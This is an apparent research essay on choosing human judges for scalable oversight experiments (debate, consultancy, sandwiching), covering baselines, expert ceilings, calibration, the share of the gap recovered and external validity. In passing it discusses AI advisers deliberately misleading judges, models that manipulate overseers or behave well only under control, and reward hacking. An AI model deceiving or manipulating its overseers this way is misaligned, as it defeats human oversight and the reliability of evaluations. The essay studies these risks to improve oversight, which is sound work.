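# Choosing Human Judges for Scalable Oversight Experiments and the Validity of Proxies

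## What the judge does in debate, consultancy and sandwiching experiments

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how a weaker supervisor can check or train a more capable AI system. Companies shape today's language models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more of the kinds of answer they rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. It can fail when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei warned in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

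A person may be unable to check an answer because it rests on chemistry they never learned, or on a document too long to read in the time available. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody could reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. A rater who can't check an answer still has to rate it, and if convincing errors get high ratings, training produces more of them.

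Most proposals for scalable oversight give the supervisor help, usually from AI systems that the supervisor has no reason to trust. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which one AI system gives an answer, an equally capable system looks for flaws in it, and a person decides which system is right. To test whether people can do this well, researchers ask a participant, called the judge, to give a verdict on questions whose answers the researchers already know. The protocol is the fixed procedure by which the judge gets help before deciding.

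### One question under four conditions

In an invented example, a town has closed an old footbridge, and a 60-page inspection report explains why. The question is whether the engineers closed the bridge because (A) its steel cables had rusted or (B) one of its piers had shifted. The right answer is B. The report has many pages on rust, with photographs, but a table near the end shows that the cables could still carry their load and that a pier had moved four centimeters.

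**The judge alone.** The judge sees only the question and the two answers, and has nobody to ask. The judge picks an answer and states a confidence, perhaps 60% for A, based on the general idea that old bridges rust.

**Consultancy.** The judge gets one adviser, human or AI, who has read the report. The researchers assign the adviser an answer to argue for, which is wrong about half the time. Suppose the adviser has to defend A. It quotes genuine passages on rust, and in several experiments software marks verbatim quotes so that the judge can rely on them. The judge may ask questions, such as whether anyone tested the strength of the cables, but the adviser can respond with another passage about rust. The judge does not know that the report contains a table that settles the matter, and sees it only by getting the adviser to reveal it. At the end the judge reports a choice and a confidence,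 as before.

The even split between right and wrong advice is deliberate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where one unreliable expert talks to one person who cannot check its claims. Consultancy is a harsh comparison because an ordinary AI assistant would be right more than half the time on many subjects. Open consultancy, where the adviser argues for the answer it chose, is closer to normal use and serves as a control for judges who simply agree with the model.

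**Debate.** Two debaters who have read the report each defend a different answer. They write their opening statements at the same time, then respond to each other over further rounds. The debater for A quotes the pages on rust. The debater for B quotes the table, which the debater for A then has to explain away. The judge still cannot open the report, but no longer has to guess which question would bring out the missing fact, because an opponent with the same information has a strong incentive to supply it. Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than maintaining one. It can fail if the debater for B overlooks the table, or if the judge overlooks the quotation from it.

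Studies differ in how much the judge may say. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges commented after every round, gave a new probability for each answer, and chose when to stop. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar interactive format and also a static one, where the judge reads a finished transcript and answers once, with a confidence between 5% and 95%. Judging a transcript mainly requires close reading, whereas steering a debate requires knowing what to ask.

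**Free conversation in a sandwiching study.** Sandwiching is an experimental setup that can be used with many protocols, including debate. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, and use the experts' answers to score the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used this setup with the simplest protocol available, an open chat. Participants had a chat window beside a panel with the question, four possible answers and a five-step confidence scale. The model did not receive the question automatically, so participants had to decide what to ask it. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's context, so a suspicious participant could ask the same question again and compare the replies.

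In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants answering questions about long stories had the text in front of them but only five minutes to answer. Under those rules, the judge of the bridge question could scroll through the report but not read all of it. A sensible judge would ask the model for a passage that gives the reason for the closure and then search the report for it. Nobody has told this model to defend A or B, so if it misleads the judge, it does so by mistake, and there is no opponent to correct it.

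### Accuracy, baseline and ceiling

The basic measure is accuracy, the percentage of verdicts that are correct. For consultancy, researchers average accuracy over two halves, the cases with right advice and the cases with wrong advice. A judge who believes every adviser scores 100% when the advice is right and 0% when it is wrong. The average is 50%, the same as random guessing on questions with two answers.

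An accuracy of 75% after a debate means little unless we know the unaided baseline, which is the same judges' accuracy without help from the protocol. This baseline may be above chance because people know something about the subject, or below chance because they share a false belief. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges of debates about little-known technologies started at 41.3% on questions with two answers, where guessing would give 50%.

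To get a baseline, Bowman and colleagues had the same participants answer a separate set of questions without the model. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer and a confidence level before the debate, then again after it. Asking a judge the same question twice lets researchers see who changed their mind and in which direction, which they can't see from two group averages. But a judge who has already committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

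The expert ceiling, at the other end, is the accuracy of people who have the knowledge or information the judge lacks. In the footbridge example, these are people who have read all 60 pages. The ceiling is easy to measure when the judge is a language model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave the judge model the hidden article and asked it the question directly. Measuring the ceiling with people takes more work, and researchers often borrow or estimate the number. For hard questions from QuALITY, a published set of reading questions about long stories, Khan and colleagues took a figure of 89% from the set's creators and treated it as a lower bound. Michael and colleagues estimated about 92.5% for their own selection, based on the debaters' opinions on whether the official answers were right. Both figures fall short of 100%,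 partly because some questions are ambiguous and some answer keys are wrong.

Michael argued in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) that if a protocol lifts non-experts to the level of experts, this would be evidence that experts using the same protocol could supervise systems beyond their own level. That is a large extrapolation, but it explains why researchers want judges to reach the ceiling and not just beat the baseline.

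### Calibration

Judges report their confidence as well as a choice, and calibration is how well that confidence matches their accuracy. A perfectly calibrated judge is right 70% of the time when claiming 70% confidence. To calculate calibration error, researchers group verdicts by stated confidence, find the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighted by the number of verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. On 60 of them the judge claims 90% confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80%, so the difference is 10 points. On the other 40 the judge claims 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%, so the difference is zero. The calibration error is then 6 points. The result depends on how researchers group the verdicts, so errors from studies with different confidence scales are not strictly comparable.

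If a judge is well calibrated, meaning that confidence tracks accuracy, a supervisor can act on the confident verdicts and set the doubtful ones aside. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts below 75% confidence in static debates, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. If a judge were badly calibrated, the same filter would keep confident mistakes.

Judges therefore need a reason to report what they really believe. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the formula

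score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer at the end and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who truly believes that B is 70% likely can expect about −0.88 by reporting 70%, and about −1.10 by reporting 90%, because the formula punishes confident errors heavily. Exaggeration loses points on average, and so does hedging. The small charge for each extra round discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have, in effect, read the whole document.

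### The share of the gap recovered

Baseline, protocol score and ceiling combine into one number:

share of the gap recovered = (protocol − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

Suppose that, over many questions like the one about the bridge, judges score 55% alone and 75% after a debate, while people who have read the documents score 95%. The debate added 20 of a possible 40 points, so the share is 20 ÷ 40, or one half. The share is 0 if the protocol doesn't improve judges' accuracy, 1 if they reach the ceiling, and negative if the protocol makes them less accurate. Burns and colleagues introduced this measure as "performance gap recovered" for strong models that learn from weak models' labels, and the same calculation works for judges.

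The share of the gap closed does not show how large the gap was. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, so their scores measure the trained model's accuracy, not the judge's. Peak accuracy was 72.6% with training on the judge's verdicts alone, 74.7% with an added critic that argued against each solution, and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Adding the critic closed roughly 45% of the gap, nearly the same share as in the footbridge example, but the gain was about 2 points instead of 20.

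An uncertain ceiling makes the share uncertain too. With a baseline of 55% and a protocol score of 75%, the share is 59% if the ceiling is 89% and 53% if the ceiling is 92.5%. It is therefore worth reporting the three raw accuracies next to any share.

### The same protocol with different judges

Two of the three numbers depend directly on who the judges are. The table gives invented results for four groups who read the same debates about bridges and similar subjects.

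| Judges | Alone | After debate | Ceiling | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful readers with no engineering knowledge | 55% | 75% | 95% | 50% |
| Careful readers with common misconceptions about bridges | 45% | 75% | 95% | 60% |
| Hurried readers who skim | 55% | 57% | 95% | 5% |
| Bridge engineers | 88% | 89% | 95% | 14% |

The debates are identical in every row, yet a researcher would conclude that debate works if the recruits were careful readers and that it is close to useless if they were in a hurry. The engineers also gain little, but this is because they could already answer most of the questions. The readers with misconceptions show the largest share because they started lower, but they end up no more accurate than the other careful readers.

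Real experiments show the same dependence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate helped most of their judge models answer questions about a hidden article, but the weakest did no better than when it answered alone. Judges with the same baseline accuracy may also respond differently to debate. Two of Carro and colleagues' judge models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, each scored about 85% before reading the debates. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 scored 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 78.9%, although Claude Sonnet 4's drop was not statistically significant.

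A single participant can noticeably shift the baseline when the group is small. Bowman and colleagues began with five people on each of their two tasks and excluded one person from each group's results because that person did better without help than the model did. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% alone, while the other four averaged 57%. Including that person would have raised the unaided baseline to about 63%. Bowman and colleagues had a good reason for the exclusion, since a sandwiching study needs participants who know less than the model, but they acknowledged that removing such people makes it harder to see the cases in which help from a model adds nothing. Whether to include an unusually able participant depends on which future overseer the participants represent.

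## Deciding which real overseer the participant stands in for

Every oversight experiment relies on an analogy between a participant working with today's model and a future overseer working with a more capable one. Bowman and colleagues made this analogy explicit for their chat experiment. Their participants had a capable model they could not trust, many ways to question it, and no sure way to tell whether a particular decision was right. The researchers expect people to be in much the same position with future models, except that nobody will have an answer key.

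The participant does not have to know as much as the future overseer. Someone who never studied chemistry can stand in for a chemistry professor if today's model is ahead of the participant in roughly the way that a future model will be ahead of the professor. But the participant should resemble the overseer in care, reasoning ability and available time. A person who skims for two minutes is a poor stand-in for a professor who would spend a week on the question, even if the knowledge gap matches.

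The experiment also has to match the real oversight setting in more than its participants. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023), a framework for experiments in political science, distinguishes populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. In an oversight experiment, the treatment includes the model as well as the protocol, so a model that errs by accident is a different treatment from one that misleads on purpose. The outcome is usually a choice among a few given answers, whereas a real overseer may have to decide whether a long piece of work is safe to use.

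The context includes time, tools, feedback and what the judge believes about the model. Bowman and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every question to show them which strategies worked. They acknowledged that this removed a major difficulty, since a real overseer must judge without an answer key whether a method is reliable enough to use. The judge's beliefs are harder to reproduce. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that even highly trained judges may assume that the model is very competent, because otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. A participant who has just heard that the adviser is wrong half the time starts out far more suspicious.

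### Three real overseers

The word "oversight" covers jobs that have little in common. One is labeling training data in bulk, with a few minutes for each judgment. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. A company hiring at that scale would probably recruit the kind of people who do such work now, so crowdworkers and vetted annotators are plausible participants in experiments on this kind of oversight.

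Participants should have some of the faults that researchers usually regret if the real overseers will have them too. Recchia and colleagues listed participants' uneven commitment as a possible limitation of their first study, which used 192 people from the crowdwork platform Prolific. But if future raters will be just as uneven, a sample of unusually keen people would make a protocol look better than it is. The task still has to resemble the real one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people use AI advice, warns that crowdworkers doing artificial tasks with little at stake may not represent real situations. Most of the studies it covers used novices.

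The second job belongs to a trained specialist who oversees an AI system in one field every day. People who already do the underlying work are the obvious participants. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recruited 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science and had them try an oversight task and sketch an interface for it. They knew grading well but had hardly ever used AI for it, so they were more like specialists new to overseeing an AI system than experienced overseers.

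A participant may also match the specialist's working conditions without matching the specialist's knowledge. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had reliably completed a small trial version. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The design assumed that participants were not experts in these subjects. They are a reasonable proxy for a conscientious generalist with a search engine, but a doubtful one for a surgeon.

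The hardest overseer to stand in for is the best available expert judging work that no human can check. Recruiting top experts does not solve the problem. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) asked 20 people who had or were working toward a PhD, preferably with a publication at a leading machine learning conference, to rank AI agents' attempts to reproduce a published result. But each participant also received the original figure that the agents were trying to reproduce, so these specialists were checking work that humans had already done. An expert at the limit of human knowledge would have no such figure.

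Researchers can score a judge only if somebody knows the answer, so the participant must know less than that person. The most plausible stand-in is therefore someone who reasons as carefully as a top expert but works in a different field, such as a physicist judging a dispute in genetics. A layperson also knows less, but may lack an expert's habits of checking.

The choice of overseer also determines whether to keep the two people whom Bowman and colleagues excluded because they did better alone than the model did. One seemed unusually good at trivia. The other, apparently a very fast reader, scored 89% alone on the timed story questions, while the rest of the group averaged 49%. A study of bulk rating should keep them, because a company that hired ten annotators could well hire two like them. They should be excluded from a study of experts who face work they cannot check, because they already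 had what the model could offer.

### Judges as they are and judges as they could be

In 2019, AI systems could not yet hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed studying the human side first, with people playing both debaters and the judge. They wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. The debaters therefore need practice, because someone who has never tried to mislead anyone may lose with a lie that a better liar would have won with. The results would then overstate the judge's ability to detect lies.

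They argued for studying the judge because debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow an argument they could never have thought of, and can test whether it is consistent with itself and with the facts they can check. They may also hold a prejudice but drop it once a debater exposes it. Honest debaters have the advantage with this judge, and the verdicts are better than the judge could reach alone. A weak judge welcomes misleading evidence that fits an existing belief and ignores the explanation of why it is misleading. Debaters who learn to win in front of this judge learn to exploit that weakness, so the verdicts may be worse than the judge's unaided opinion.

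If this picture is right, debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability and fails when they are below it. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition and gave two ways it could be wrong. The region between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They did not know whether people are above the threshold.

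A sharp threshold in judge skill would make the choice of participants critical. Debate could fail with every crowdworker in a study but work with trained specialists, or succeed with graduate students but fail when a company used it with bulk raters. With a wide middle region, results would change gradually with skill, so results from a moderately skilled group would provide some evidence about less and more skilled groups.

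The threshold presumably depends on the protocol too. Irving and Askell described an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The judge chose the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never corrected because they couldn't tell what the judge was thinking. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest debater. Two informal debates can't establish how often such misunderstandings mislead judges, but the obstacle in the first was a simple confusion that a better procedure might have removed.

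They hoped to find or produce "superjudges", an idea modeled on Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a large study of how well people predict world events. Some amateurs in the study, known as superforecasters, were much more accurate than their peers and many professionals, and remained so for years. Their success came from identifiable habits of thought and increased with practice and teamwork. Among forecasters in general, even brief training in probability still improved accuracy one to two years later.

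Whether judging works like forecasting was an open question. Irving and Askell asked how well a random untrained person would judge, whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, whether the skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether people can learn it. They also asked which questions people answer well, what rules would make debates easier to judge, and whether teams beat individuals. Whether the skill carries over matters most for choosing participants, because researchers need known answers to score judges but want to rely on them where nobody knows the answer. Irving and Askell suspected that judging an argument is a different skill from knowing a subject, and noted evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

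They also argued that oversight experiments need not sample people the way most social science does. Most social scientists want to describe people in everyday life, so a specially selected and trained group is a defect in their studies. Designing an oversight system is an engineering problem, so the designer can train judges who need it and leave out people who judge badly, as long as the selection does not introduce too much bias of its own. An experiment may therefore use quite unusual people and still be informative, provided that the real system will use people like them.

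How selective a laboratory can be depends on how many overseers it needs. A laboratory that needs 50 expert overseers could test 1,000 candidates and keep the best 5%. A laboratory that needs 20,000 raters would have to test 400,000 people to be as selective. Results from superjudges are therefore more relevant to a small expert panel than to bulk labeling.

### Cotra's sandwich and its critics

Bowman and colleagues took the idea of sandwiching from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra's example was GPT-3, a language model that had been trained on a great deal of medical writing but tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. The challenge was to get that advice from the model with the help of people who had less medical knowledge than it did. Cotra suggested similar projects in which people who can't program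 supervise a coding model, or people who barely know French supervise a translation model.

A company would normally hire the best overseers it could find. Cotra's design deliberately uses non-experts, as practice for a time when no human is good enough to oversee AI models. These participants must not have access to the experts' knowledge. In the full design, they keep working on the model until they are convinced it is reliable, and the experts check it only after that. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using a fixed model and existing answer keys.

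Sandwiching requires experts who are better than the model, and none remain once the model surpasses every human. Cotra argued that methods developed before that point stand a good chance of working just beyond it. If the same tools let beginners, intermediates and near-experts supervise a model well in several fields, without relying on more expert people, there is no particular reason to expect the tools to fail when the model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. As a check, Cotra suggested giving the same tools to top stock analysts and to ordinary people, to see whether the two groups train models that behave alike. If they do, the result no longer depends much on how expert the humans were.

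Supporting this argument requires recruiting people at several levels of skill, because a study with a single group can supply only one point on the curve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distrusted the extrapolation. The tools might have worked only because the AI was still too weak to model human psychology in detail, researchers had not yet optimized it very hard, or it had not yet changed its own surroundings. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list such conditions openly. Cotra's claim covered only a small step past the best humans, but this does not fully answer the objection, because the ability to manipulate an overseer could appear within that step. Cotra also conceded that the suggested projects were not designed to expose a model that behaves well only while it is under control, though milder forms of such behavior would probably appear first and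 give researchers something to study.

Yudkowsky nevertheless saw a use for the design. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool gullible people, and people who are harder to fool could check whether they succeeded. On this view, the lower group should be gullible in the relevant way, and just knowing less may not be enough.

Evan Hubinger, of the same institute, worried that researchers would spend their time on product engineering for medicine or programming and learn little about supervision. He preferred that they work directly on making models answer honestly. Cotra replied that this goal would attract work on errors people can already spot, whereas the interesting cases are those where the model knows more than its supervisors. Hubinger thought this was a good point and became more favorable, but he still feared that a lot of engineering would be wasted.

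John Wentworth expected the central difficulty to remain however many impressive demonstrations there were, because people reward what looks good to them and often can't tell that from what is good. He compared the sandwiching setup to a business owner who needs a contract and a lawyer who can write one. The owner can't judge the draft, the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, and centuries of practice have not produced a good solution. Cotra agreed that the experts must stay out of the training process, but thought too few people had worked on the problem to say whether it was easy or very hard.

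Charlie Steiner raised a different problem with moral questions. If the less expert group opposes abortion and the experts support abortion rights, the groups may disagree without either having made a mistake. Cotra answered that what matters is whether the evaluators can tell what is going on, which can be as hard in medicine as in ethics. That is true of the methods of supervision, but scoring is still a problem. When participants and experts want different things, the participants shouldn't be expected to match the experts' answers, and choosing different participants changes the goal as well as the accuracy. Sandwiching is more valid where both groups would accept the same answer once they had seen the evidence.

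### What can carry over to the real overseer

These disputes involve two kinds of validity. One is construct validity, the degree to which an experiment measures what it claims to measure. Irving and Askell give an example from a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, while the judge sees almost none of it. The honest player usually won in informal play. But a judge could ruin the game by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent details that fast. An experimenter who counted those wins as successes for debate would be measuring how slowly people invent false details, a limit that an AI debater might not share.

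External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for social science experimenters, uses a standard definition that also includes other treatments. A successful strategy in the first study by Recchia and colleagues might not work under a different treatment. Many participants who did well caught the model in contradictions. When the researchers had a model imitate the most successful participant's style of questioning, it reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 75% for the original model's direct answers. The strategy worked on the original model, but it would probably not work on one that stays consistent when it is wrong, whether because it is deceiving the judge or because its errors agree with each other.

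An accuracy figure is the kind of result least likely to carry over, since it depends on everything at once:

accuracy = *f*(protocol, skill, time, pay, task, model, …)

*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) uses a general equation of this type to separate the size of an effect from its direction. The size carries over only if the protocol has the same effect whatever the values of the other factors. The direction carries over under the much weaker condition that the better protocol stays better as those factors change. The invented figures below show one case in which this weaker condition holds and one in which it fails.

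| Judges | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with 20 minutes | 55% | 70% | +15 points |
| Researchers with several hours | 72% | 78% | +6 points |
| Hurried raters with two minutes | 54% | 51% | −3 points |

Someone who used the students' results to predict the researchers' would be wrong to expect 70% accuracy or a gain of 15 points, but right to choose debate. Choosing debate for the hurried raters would be a mistake, perhaps because a debate takes longer to read than one adviser's argument.

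Experimental economists have faced the same question about students. In laboratory auctions with student bidders, public information about an item's value lowered the seller's revenue because it corrected bidders who would otherwise have paid too much. Kessler and Vesterlund expect it to lower revenue with oil executives too, though by a different amount, because the information should help anyone who makes that mistake. A claim that debate beats consultancy for every kind of judge needs a similar reason.

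Irving and Askell likewise hoped that a finding of the form "structure A beats structure B" would hold even when an exact accuracy figure did not. But under their own threshold model, the ranking could depend on the judge. If debate needs a fairly strong judge, and a simpler protocol works less well but needs almost no skill, the simpler protocol would win with weak judges and debate would win with strong ones. Two of Carro and colleagues' judge models responded in opposite ways, which is weak evidence of this risk. It is safest to compare protocols using judges at two or more skill levels, with at least one below the likely overseer's and one above.

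Irving and Askell thought that negative results might deserve more trust than positive ones, because they expected alignment to get harder as systems improve. A protocol that fails with today's models would then be unlikely to succeed with better ones. This inference holds only if the judges were at least as good as the real overseers will be, so a failure with distracted crowdworkers is weak evidence about how the protocol would work with a panel of trained specialists.

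Even if a ranking of protocols carries over perfectly from participants to real overseers, the best protocol may not be good enough. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants using the model averaged 75% accuracy on the exam questions, well above their unaided baseline and above the model's own best result of 66%. But when the group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on about one question in five. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

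## Creating a gap in knowledge or ability between judge and AI

Researchers learn little about oversight from a judge who could have answered the question alone, so an experiment has to put the judge at a disadvantage. It can hide a text from the judge that the AI can read, use judges who never studied the subject, or use a model more capable than the judge in general. Future overseers will probably face all of these disadvantages at once, but most experiments reproduce only one or two.

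### Hiding a story from the judge

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both hid a short story from their judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset for which crowdworkers read a whole document and wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers. Other crowdworkers then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the document. Both teams chose questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong and all of the unhurried readers got right. For each question, they kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

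The stories are science fiction, so general knowledge rarely helps. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so the wording may have contained clues to the correct answer. Each judge could use a story only once, because a debate reveals part of the plot.

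The stories in Michael and colleagues' study averaged 27,700 characters. In each round, the two debaters could together quote up to 500 characters, or 1.8% of the average story. By the end of a debate between humans, the judge had seen about 3.5% of the story and depended on what the debaters said for the rest.

Withholding the passage from judges imitates a future in which the AI has read far more than its overseer has time to, such as every record of a large company. It also lets researchers recruit careful, intelligent judges without worrying that they already know the answer. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) limited access instead, giving judges 90 seconds with the passage.

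### Why verified quotations help

In a hidden-story debate, the judge can be certain only of quotations that have been checked against the story. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Without this tool, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out.

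Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotation tool matters, using GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

The software confirms that the words are in the story, but not that the debater has used them fairly. Some answers also have no sentence that proves them. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

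A future overseer may have no comparable way to check claims. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on evidence that somebody can check, such as trusted publications, simulations or experimental data. But a model may also draw on information from its training that it cannot trace to any source. A debate about a new scientific claim could depend on whether an inference is sound, which text-matching software cannot verify.

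### Not having read is different from not understanding

A judge who has not read the story can still understand the decisive sentence once a debater quotes it, because it is in ordinary English and concerns people with familiar motives. In the closed footbridge example, the judge needs somebody to point out the table, but can then read that a pier moved four centimeters.

Suppose the decisive evidence is a line in a proof or a spectrum from a chemistry experiment, and the judge has never studied the subject. An honest debater can quote the evidence in full, but the judge won't understand it. The debater then has to explain it, the opponent will offer a different explanation, and the judge must choose between them without being able to check either against the evidence.

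Quotations can completely close a gap in knowledge of the story, since debaters could in principle reveal all of it, but they cannot close a gap in reasoning ability. Good results in experiments that hide the story from judges are therefore evidence that debate brings out relevant facts, but much weaker evidence that it helps people evaluate reasoning they could not follow alone. Both research teams acknowledged this limit. Michael and colleagues wrote that they had studied only "a limited notion of expertise gap", and that larger differences in knowledge, reasoning or persuasion might produce other results.

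### Choosing people without the knowledge

Researchers can test whether judges can evaluate what they do not understand by recruiting people who lack the necessary training and showing them all the information. But intelligent people with a search engine may learn enough to answer, so researchers have to check that the gap is real.

The best-known check of this kind comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search should not be enough to answer them. The non-experts who tested them were PhD candidates in other fields with an incentive to do well, according to the essay *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says that specialists tried each other's questions, and that the chemistry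 questions proved very hard for physicists.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that these non-experts got only 34% of questions right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified themselves.

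The experts' errors make the ceiling uncertain. One of the people who made GPQA wrote in a post published by NYU that up to about a third of the questions collected might contain mistakes, although some of the disagreement must come from experts getting a hard question wrong. GPQA Diamond, a stricter subset, keeps 198 questions that both expert testers answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. This removes many doubtful questions, but it also selects for questions on which the non-experts were unlucky. New non-experts would probably do somewhat better than the original ones, so experimenters need to measure the baseline again with their own participants.

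GPQA's human scores are still useful, but its model scores are out of date. When it came out, the best model got 39%, only slightly more than the non-experts. Reasoning models passed the experts within roughly a year. GPT-6 Astra now leads the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, with 96.3%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the questions from its general index of model ability because they no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

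The gap between a lay judge and a current model is therefore much larger than it was in 2023, but the original sandwiching setup no longer holds, because the model is now at least as capable as the experts. Researchers can still score judges with the answer key, but a judge who always accepted the model's own answer would be right on about 96% of the Diamond questions. The experiment would test oversight only if researchers assigned the model wrong answers to argue for or chose questions it gets wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) partly took the second approach, using only questions on which its expert models disagreed, drawn from GPQA and two other hard benchmarks.

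Using non-experts as judges imitates an important feature of future oversight, in which the overseer can see the evidence, think carefully and search the web, and still be unable to check the answer. But non-experts lack an expert's habits of checking, such as consulting the right databases and recognizing suspicious results, so using them may make oversight look harder than it will be.

Non-experts may also be able to understand the relevant facts but not know them. For example, in their debates about little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research and then gave up. Anybody can understand both statements, so this gap is closer than GPQA's to the gap created by hiding a text from the judge. Carro and colleagues maintained it by telling participants not to use the internet,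 books or chatbots, whereas GPQA's questions stayed hard without such a rule.

### Using a model that is more capable in general

Carro and colleagues also relied on a broader difference, because their debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which has knowledge of far more subjects than any participant. They argued that a future AI will be ahead of its overseers in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge together, and that an experiment should ideally include several of these differences. A generally more capable model may also be more persuasive, while hiding a story from the judge does not guarantee a more persuasive debater.

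The drawback is that nobody knows exactly how large the gap is on a particular question. A model may score very well on general tests and still know no more than the judge about, say, supersonic aviation policy. The judges' answers before the debate show what they already knew, but Carro and colleagues did not report how often the debaters could answer the same questions. They reasoned that arguing well for a false statement also requires other abilities.

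A debate cannot pass on knowledge that neither debater has. When Khan and colleagues tried GPQA with GPT-4 debaters, they noticed that the debaters knew too little to argue persuasively. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Testing the judge and the model separately on the same questions would show whether there is a gap for the protocol to close.

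Experiments with human judges have so far relied partly on the judges' lack of knowledge to create this gap. Today's models are not better than careful people at everything, so researchers still have to choose questions on which the model has the advantage. Having a weaker language model judge a stronger one can create a gap that is more purely one of ability, but the experiment then has no human judge.

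### The NYU code-debate pilots

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how a team at New York University's Alignment Research Group tried to create a large gap in understanding without hiding anything from the judges. The team asked people who could not program to answer questions about computer code. Each judge saw a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, one of which was a plausible wrong answer written by GPT-4. Judges could also search the web.

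The team ran two pilots, each with five non-programmers hired through the annotation company Pareto. These people had already worked as judges for Khan and colleagues, so they needed little new instruction. Each person judged two debates and two consultancies, making ten of each per pilot, and each pilot used only four questions.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | HumanEval (easier) | APPS, interview level (harder) |
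| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Correct verdicts, debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts, consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability given to the right answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average probability given to the right answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |
| Average turns, debate / consultancy | 5.5 / 7.4 | 7.6 / 8.1 |
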